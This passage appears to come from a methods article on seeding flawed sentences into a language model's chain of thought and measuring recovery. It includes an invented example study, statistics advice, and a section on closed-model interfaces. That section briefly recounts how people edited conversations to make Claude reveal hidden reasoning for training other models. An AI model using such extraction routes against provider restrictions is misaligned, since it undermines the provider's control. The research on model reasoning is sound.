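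Deleting sentences in this way shows which ones made the rest of this particular chain likely, not whether the model would have reached a different conclusion without them. It also brings back the problem of off-policy text, because the chain still contains later sentences that the model might never have written without the deleted one. It could still save a lot of work as a quick way to choose which sentences to resample properly.

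### Checking whether the seeded stance matters naturally

An experimenter with a seed in mind can test whether the seed's stance changes the answer when the model takes that stance unaided, without scoring whole chains. Suppose the experimenter searches a large set of unseeded chains and finds 12 in which the model argues that leaving the dose out would be kinder. For each chain, the experimenter samples 100 continuations from just before the sentence that makes this argument and 100 from just after it, then sets aside any of the first 100 that immediately make the same argument. This takes 2,400 continuations in total.

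Suppose 75% of continuations end in "record it" without the argument and 45% with it. The argument then lowers the rate by 30 percentage points when it appears in the model's own reasoning, compared with 20 points for the handwritten seed in the original example. The seed does contain an argument that affects the model's answer, though it may understate the harm. The 12 chains may also have been more likely to reach the bad answer before the argument appeared, so a fairer comparison would insert the seed at the same 12 points.

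If the argument lowers performance by only 2 points when the model writes it unprompted, the model probably writes it after it has mostly settled on an answer. A high recovery rate from that seed would then be very weak evidence about how the model handles bad reasoning, because the argument doesn't mislead it. If the handwritten seed instead lowered performance by 20 points, it would have an effect that the model's own version doesn't, perhaps because it comes earlier or sounds more certain.

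If an argument is resilient, meaning the model tends to reach it eventually whatever it writes first, many of the unseeded baseline continuations will contain it too. Adding it at the start would then change little, even if the argument has a strong effect. The experimenter can check this by counting how many unseeded continuations contain the argument at any point.

Reading the chains is a poor substitute for this test. Du and colleagues describe two steps in one geometry solution that both begin with a question about whether there was an error. One made no difference, and the other raised the chance that the model would reach its final answer from 52% to 94%. When they asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text, the best model did better than chance but scored far below the maximum the data allowed. Models trained for the task did reasonably well on chains that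 ended in wrong answers and poorly on those that ended in right ones.

On moral questions, there may also be no step that drives the conclusion. Du and colleagues gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model 100 everyday conflicts in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong. In 58% of its responses, at least one step was consequential. When the prompt included a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, that share fell to 15%, and the model judged the writer not to be in the wrong 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the hint. The hint had mostly determined the answer before the reasoning began. If the nurse's question has a similar effect on a model, because of its wording or the model's training, no sentence in the chain will score highly. If a seed then changes nothing, that would be because the answer was already fixed, not because the model had corrected a mistake.

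## Running and reporting a controlled comparison

An experimenter can combine the methods described so far in one study that measures how much hand-written seeds distort the results, and why. The study in this section is invented, including its results. It compares recovery from hand-written seeds with recovery from the model's own flawed reasoning, on moral dilemmas like the nurse's.

### The design

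The experimenter collects 40 dilemmas that have a defensible sound answer. Without inserted text, the model usually reaches that answer, but it sometimes opens its reasoning with a flawed sentence. All inserted text goes at the start of the chain of thought, and the continuations without inserted text begin there too.

| Condition | Text inserted in the nurse's case |
|---|---|
| No seed | None |
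| Neutral text | "The nurse is asking about an entry in a patient's record." |
| Hand-written flawed seed | "Since no one was hurt, leaving it out is the kinder choice." |
| Own flawed seed, sampled from the model at this point | "An entry would only worry the family." |
| Paraphrased flawed seed, the own seed rewritten by another model | "Writing it down would do nothing except upset the relatives." |

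Each condition with inserted text has five texts per dilemma and 20 continuations per text, which makes 4,000 continuations across the 40 dilemmas. The experimenter samples 100 unseeded continuations per dilemma to match that total.

Each of the three kinds of seed also has a sound version, which is a reason to record the dose. Including the sound versions brings the study to eight conditions and 32,000 continuations, or about 32 million tokens at 1,000 tokens per continuation. Finding the flawed seeds adds little to that total unless they are very rare.

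Eight conditions allow 28 pairwise comparisons, and a few could show large differences by chance. The experimenter should therefore name the main comparison in advance, which here is between hand-written flawed seeds and the model's own. The judge that scores the endings should see only the final answer, so that it can't easily tell which condition an ending came from.

### What each comparison isolates

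Own and paraphrased seeds make the same argument at the same point, so a difference between their recovery rates comes from style. Hand-written and own seeds differ in style, content and how well they fit the context. Comparing them can't separate these causes, but it shows how far the usual method's result is from the quantity the experimenter wants.

Comparing flawed seeds with sound ones separates the effect of a seed's stance from the effect of inserting text. If any inserted sentence disrupted the model's reasoning, sound seeds would also lower the share of sound endings. The comparison is cleanest for hand-written seeds, because the experimenter can change only the words that carry the stance. A model that usually reasons well will assign higher probability to its own sound sentences than to its flawed ones, so the experimenter should, where possible, choose sound seeds with surprisal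 similar to that of the flawed seeds.

Neutral text shows what it costs to start from a fixed sentence that takes no side.

### Reading the results

| Condition | Sound endings, flawed or no stance | Sound endings, sound stance |
|---|---|---|
| No seed | 90% | – |
| Neutral text | 88% | – |
| Hand-written seed | 78% | 93% |
| Own seed | 60% | 96% |
| Paraphrased seed | 63% | 95% |

The rate with neutral text is 2 points below the unseeded rate, so inserting a sentence has little effect by itself. The rate is 12 points below with hand-written flawed seeds and 30 points below with the model's own flawed seeds. An experimenter who used only hand-written seeds would report less than half the harm caused by the model's own.

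Recovery is 78% with hand-written seeds and 60% with the model's own seeds, a gap of 18 points. Paraphrasing the model's own seeds raises recovery to 63%, so this change in style accounts for 3 of the 18 points. The other 15 come from content and fit to the context, along with any difference between the writer's style and the paraphrasing model's. To separate these further, the experimenter could ask the person who wrote the seeds to restate the model's arguments in their own words.

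Stance changes the rate by 36 points for the model's own seeds (96 − 60) and by 15 points for hand-written ones (93 − 78). The model is therefore responding to what the sentences argue, but less so when they are hand-written. Most of the evidence comes from the flawed seeds, because sound seeds can't raise a 90% rate by more than 10 points.

### Why dilemmas are the unit of analysis

Treating the 4,000 continuations in each condition as independent observations would give a 95% interval of about 18 ± 2 points for the main gap, which is far too narrow.

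Continuations of the same dilemma resemble one another because, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains, they share the prompt's difficulty, its topic and whatever influence it has on the model. Counting them separately makes the confidence interval too narrow but leaves the estimate unchanged, so a reader is unlikely to notice the error. The paper discloses that some of its own tests use 195 rows from only 75 prompts.

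Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the repeated answers to each question first, then calculating the uncertainty across questions. When two conditions use the same questions, the calculation should use the difference on each question. For this study, the steps are:

1. For each dilemma, average the 100 continuations from hand-written seeds and the 100 from own seeds.
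2. Subtract one average from the other, which leaves 40 differences.
3. Calculate their mean (18 points) and standard deviation (25 points).
4. Divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of dilemmas to get the standard error.

standard error = 25 ÷ √40 ≈ 4.0 points

95% interval = 18 ± 2.02 × 4.0 ≈ 18 ± 8 points

The multiplier is 2.02 instead of the usual 1.96 because the experimenter estimated the standard deviation from only 40 differences. The average gap is probably between 10 and 26 points, but the gap varies a lot between dilemmas. If the differences are roughly bell-shaped, the model recovers more often from its own seeds than from hand-written ones on about nine of the 40 dilemmas.

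A modest correlation is enough to make the interval four times as wide. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, gives the standard formula from survey sampling:

variance inflation = 1 + correlation × (observations per group − 1)

With 100 continuations per dilemma, a correlation of 0.14 multiplies the variance by about 15, and therefore the standard error by nearly four.

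The ±2 interval measures only how much the gap would vary if the experimenter sampled again from the same dilemmas and seeds. Most readers want to know what would happen on other dilemmas of the same kind.

Near-copies of a dilemma don't count as separate dilemmas either. One of Miller's examples is a mathematics test whose 2,500 questions are 250 questions in ten languages. Treating each question and its translations as one group nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Ten versions of the nurse's case with different drugs would need to be grouped the same way.

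**More dilemmas help more than more continuations.** Sampling noise in the continuations contributes very little to the 25-point standard deviation, so unlimited continuations would narrow the interval only from ±8 to about ±7.7, whereas 80 dilemmas would narrow it to about ±5.6. Ten seeds with ten continuations each are also better than five seeds with 20 each, because they average over more arguments.

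**Small effects need many dilemmas.** Suppose the style effect has a standard deviation of 12 points between dilemmas, less than the main gap because each paraphrase has a matching original. Its interval is then 3 ± 4 points. The study can't establish that style has any effect, but it makes a large one unlikely. By Miller's sample-size formula, detecting a true 3-point effect 80% of the time would take about 126 dilemmas:

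(1.96 + 0.84)² × 12² ÷ 3² ≈ 126

**Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise.** It makes repeated answers agree, but it can increase the differences between questions. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success on true-or-false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At zero temperature, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0, which triples the variance between questions. Similarly, a model that recovers from a given seed 60% of the time could recover from it every time at zero temperature.

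**Forty dilemmas may be too few for some standard methods.** Cluster-robust standard errors, a common correction for grouped data, tend to understate uncertainty when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. For grouped questions, it proposes a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. The 40 differences here are averages over many continuations, so the normal approximation should suit them better than it suits single right-or-wrong answers, but the experimenter should still plot them and check for a few dilemmas with extreme differences.

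A mixed-effects regression, which estimates both the average effect and how dilemmas vary, is a reasonable alternative, but it has to let the effect of the seed's source vary between dilemmas. If only the overall recovery rate can vary, the regression treats the gap as the same in every dilemma and will make the 18-point gap look more certain than it is.

### Two other patterns of results

The same design could have produced quite different conclusions.

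| Condition | Original results | All seeds alike | Large style effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seed | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Neutral text | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Hand-written flawed seed | 78% | 62% | 78% |
| Own flawed seed | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Paraphrased flawed seed | 63% | 61% | 75% |

If all the flawed seeds behave alike, hand-written seeds are probably good enough for this model and this kind of dilemma, and future experiments could use them instead of sampling. But with the same spread between dilemmas, the gap would be 2 ± 8 points, so the true difference could still be as large as 10. Narrowing the interval to ±5 would take about 100 dilemmas. An experimenter who wants to show that the two sources are equivalent should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

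All three seeds could also come out at around 88%, the same as the neutral text. That result would be much less useful, because none of the seeds would have affected the model.

If paraphrasing accounts for 15 of the 18 points, the style effect is large. Phrasing unlike the model's own would then raise the recovery rate even when the model makes the same argument itself. Choosing better arguments would do little to fix the hand-written seeds, and any experiment that borrows text from another model would be suspect. This result would be surprising because Wang and colleagues found that phrasing had little effect on resistance, so the experimenter should first check whether the paraphrases weakened the arguments.

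### Checking the paraphrases

Wang and colleagues gave the paraphrasing models the text but not the question, and asked them to keep longer texts within 20% of the original length. The researchers then checked again whether another model could tell which option each text favoured. The share of texts that passed changed by only 0.2% on average after paraphrasing.

That check covers the direction of the stance but not its strength. "An entry might worry the family" takes the same side as "An entry would only worry the family", but it is easier to dismiss. If paraphrases tend to be milder, the model will recover from them more often and the experimenter will mistake this for an effect of style.

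To test strength, the experimenter can show a judge model each original next to its paraphrase, in random order and without labels, and ask which argues more forcefully. If strength hasn't changed, each side should win about 100 of the study's 200 comparisons. A split more uneven than about 114 to 86 would be a warning that the paraphrasing changed it. A person should also read a sample and list the reasons given in each version, because a paraphrase can add or lose one. When a paraphrase fails, the experimenter should drop its original too, so that both conditions contain the same arguments.

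Comparing the surprisal of the paraphrases and the originals under the tested model also helps check that the paraphrases are unlike the model's own writing. If the paraphrases' surprisal is no higher, a small style effect may only mean that the style hardly changed.

### Why detected seeds should stay in the analysis

A model may flag some kinds of seed as inserted more often than others. Dropping the flagged trials, to keep only those in which the seed went unnoticed, would therefore change which arguments remain.

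Suppose half the seeds are crude and half are subtle. The model recovers from 90% of the crude ones and 30% of the subtle ones, however they are phrased. Own and paraphrased seeds therefore both have a recovery rate of 60%, and style has no effect. Now suppose the model never flags its own seeds, but flags 80% of the crude paraphrases and 20% of the subtle ones, and that flagging is otherwise unrelated to recovery. Out of 100 crude and 100 subtle trials with paraphrases, 20 crude and 80 subtle ones remain:

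(20 × 90% + 80 × 30%) ÷ 100 = 42%

The experimenter would conclude that paraphrasing lowers recovery by 18 points, when it has no effect. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, depending on which seeds the model flags. If the model flags a seed because it has just rejected the seed's reasoning, dropping the trial removes a recovery from the data.

The main estimate should therefore include every trial, with the detection rate for each condition reported next to it. To study seeds that go unnoticed, an experimenter should make the seeds harder to notice and rerun the study.

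Other exclusions can cause the same problem. If some continuations hit the token limit before giving an answer, the experimenter can count them all as sound, then all as unsound, and report both results.

### When the interface does not allow the experiment

Researchers can no longer run this study on most leading closed models through their public interfaces. The restrictions below come from documentation current between September and early December 2026, and they change often.

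- **Claude.** Current models reject prefills, and Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary, which a different model writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* adds that these two models always have thinking available, so an experimenter can't switch it off and use the visible reply instead.
- **GPT.** According to OpenAI, reasoning tokens are not visible through its interface, and the reasoning that developers pass from one turn to the next is encrypted.
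- **Gemini.** Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries accompanied by an encrypted record of the reasoning. Developers who manage the conversation themselves must send that record back unmodified.

Working around these limits has become harder. Asking a model to write its reasoning in the visible reply may fail, because several recent Claude models can refuse attempts to extract their reasoning. Editing an earlier part of a conversation while keeping the hidden reasoning also fails on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people used such edits to make Claude reveal its reasoning so they could train other models on it.

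DeepSeek is an exception. Its *Chat Completions API* describes a test feature that accepts inserted text in both the chain of thought and the answer, and the interface returns the model's reasoning. The interface also returns token probabilities, but only for tokens the model generates, so it can't directly score a seed. Any token outside the 20 most likely gets a placeholder value, which would hide how unlikely it was.

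An interface can also accept a prefill without using it properly. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider with unfinished sentences such as "I prefer coffee because I". Only 23 passed, which required the model to continue the sentence in all three tests instead of starting afresh or repeating the text.

When a study can't be run on a closed model, the best option is usually to run it on an open one. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, for example, covers open models whose full reasoning is available. An experimenter who runs such a model directly can insert exact tokens and score every seed. The result applies to the open model, though, and is only weak evidence about a closed one.

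A second option is to put the flawed stance in a made-up earlier answer, then ask the closed model for its final view. This tests whether the model departs from a position it appears to have taken, not whether it recovers within its reasoning. Summaries of the model's reasoning are a poor substitute for the full text because they may leave out a mistake that the model made and then corrected. Another model also writes them, so their sentences can't serve as the tested model's own seeds.

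### What a report should state

| The report should state | If it is missing, a reader should ask |
|---|---|
| The model version, the settings and exactly where the text went | Was this the model's actual reasoning, or an imitation in its visible reply? |
| The unseeded and neutral rates, measured from the same point | How much did the seed change? |
| Every seed, its source and the rule for selecting it | Could the model have written this here? |
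| How many dilemmas the experimenter considered, and why some were dropped | Do the results apply only where the model was already unsure? |
| Which answer counts as sound, and how hedged endings were scored | Would I have scored these endings the same way? |
| The checks on paraphrases, including their strength | Did the rewriting weaken the argument? |
| Detection rates and exclusions for each condition | Which trials are missing, and from which conditions? |
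| The numbers of dilemmas, seeds and continuations, and the unit behind each interval | Are these 4,000 observations really 40 dilemmas? |
| The result for each dilemma | Do a few dilemmas produce most of the effect? |
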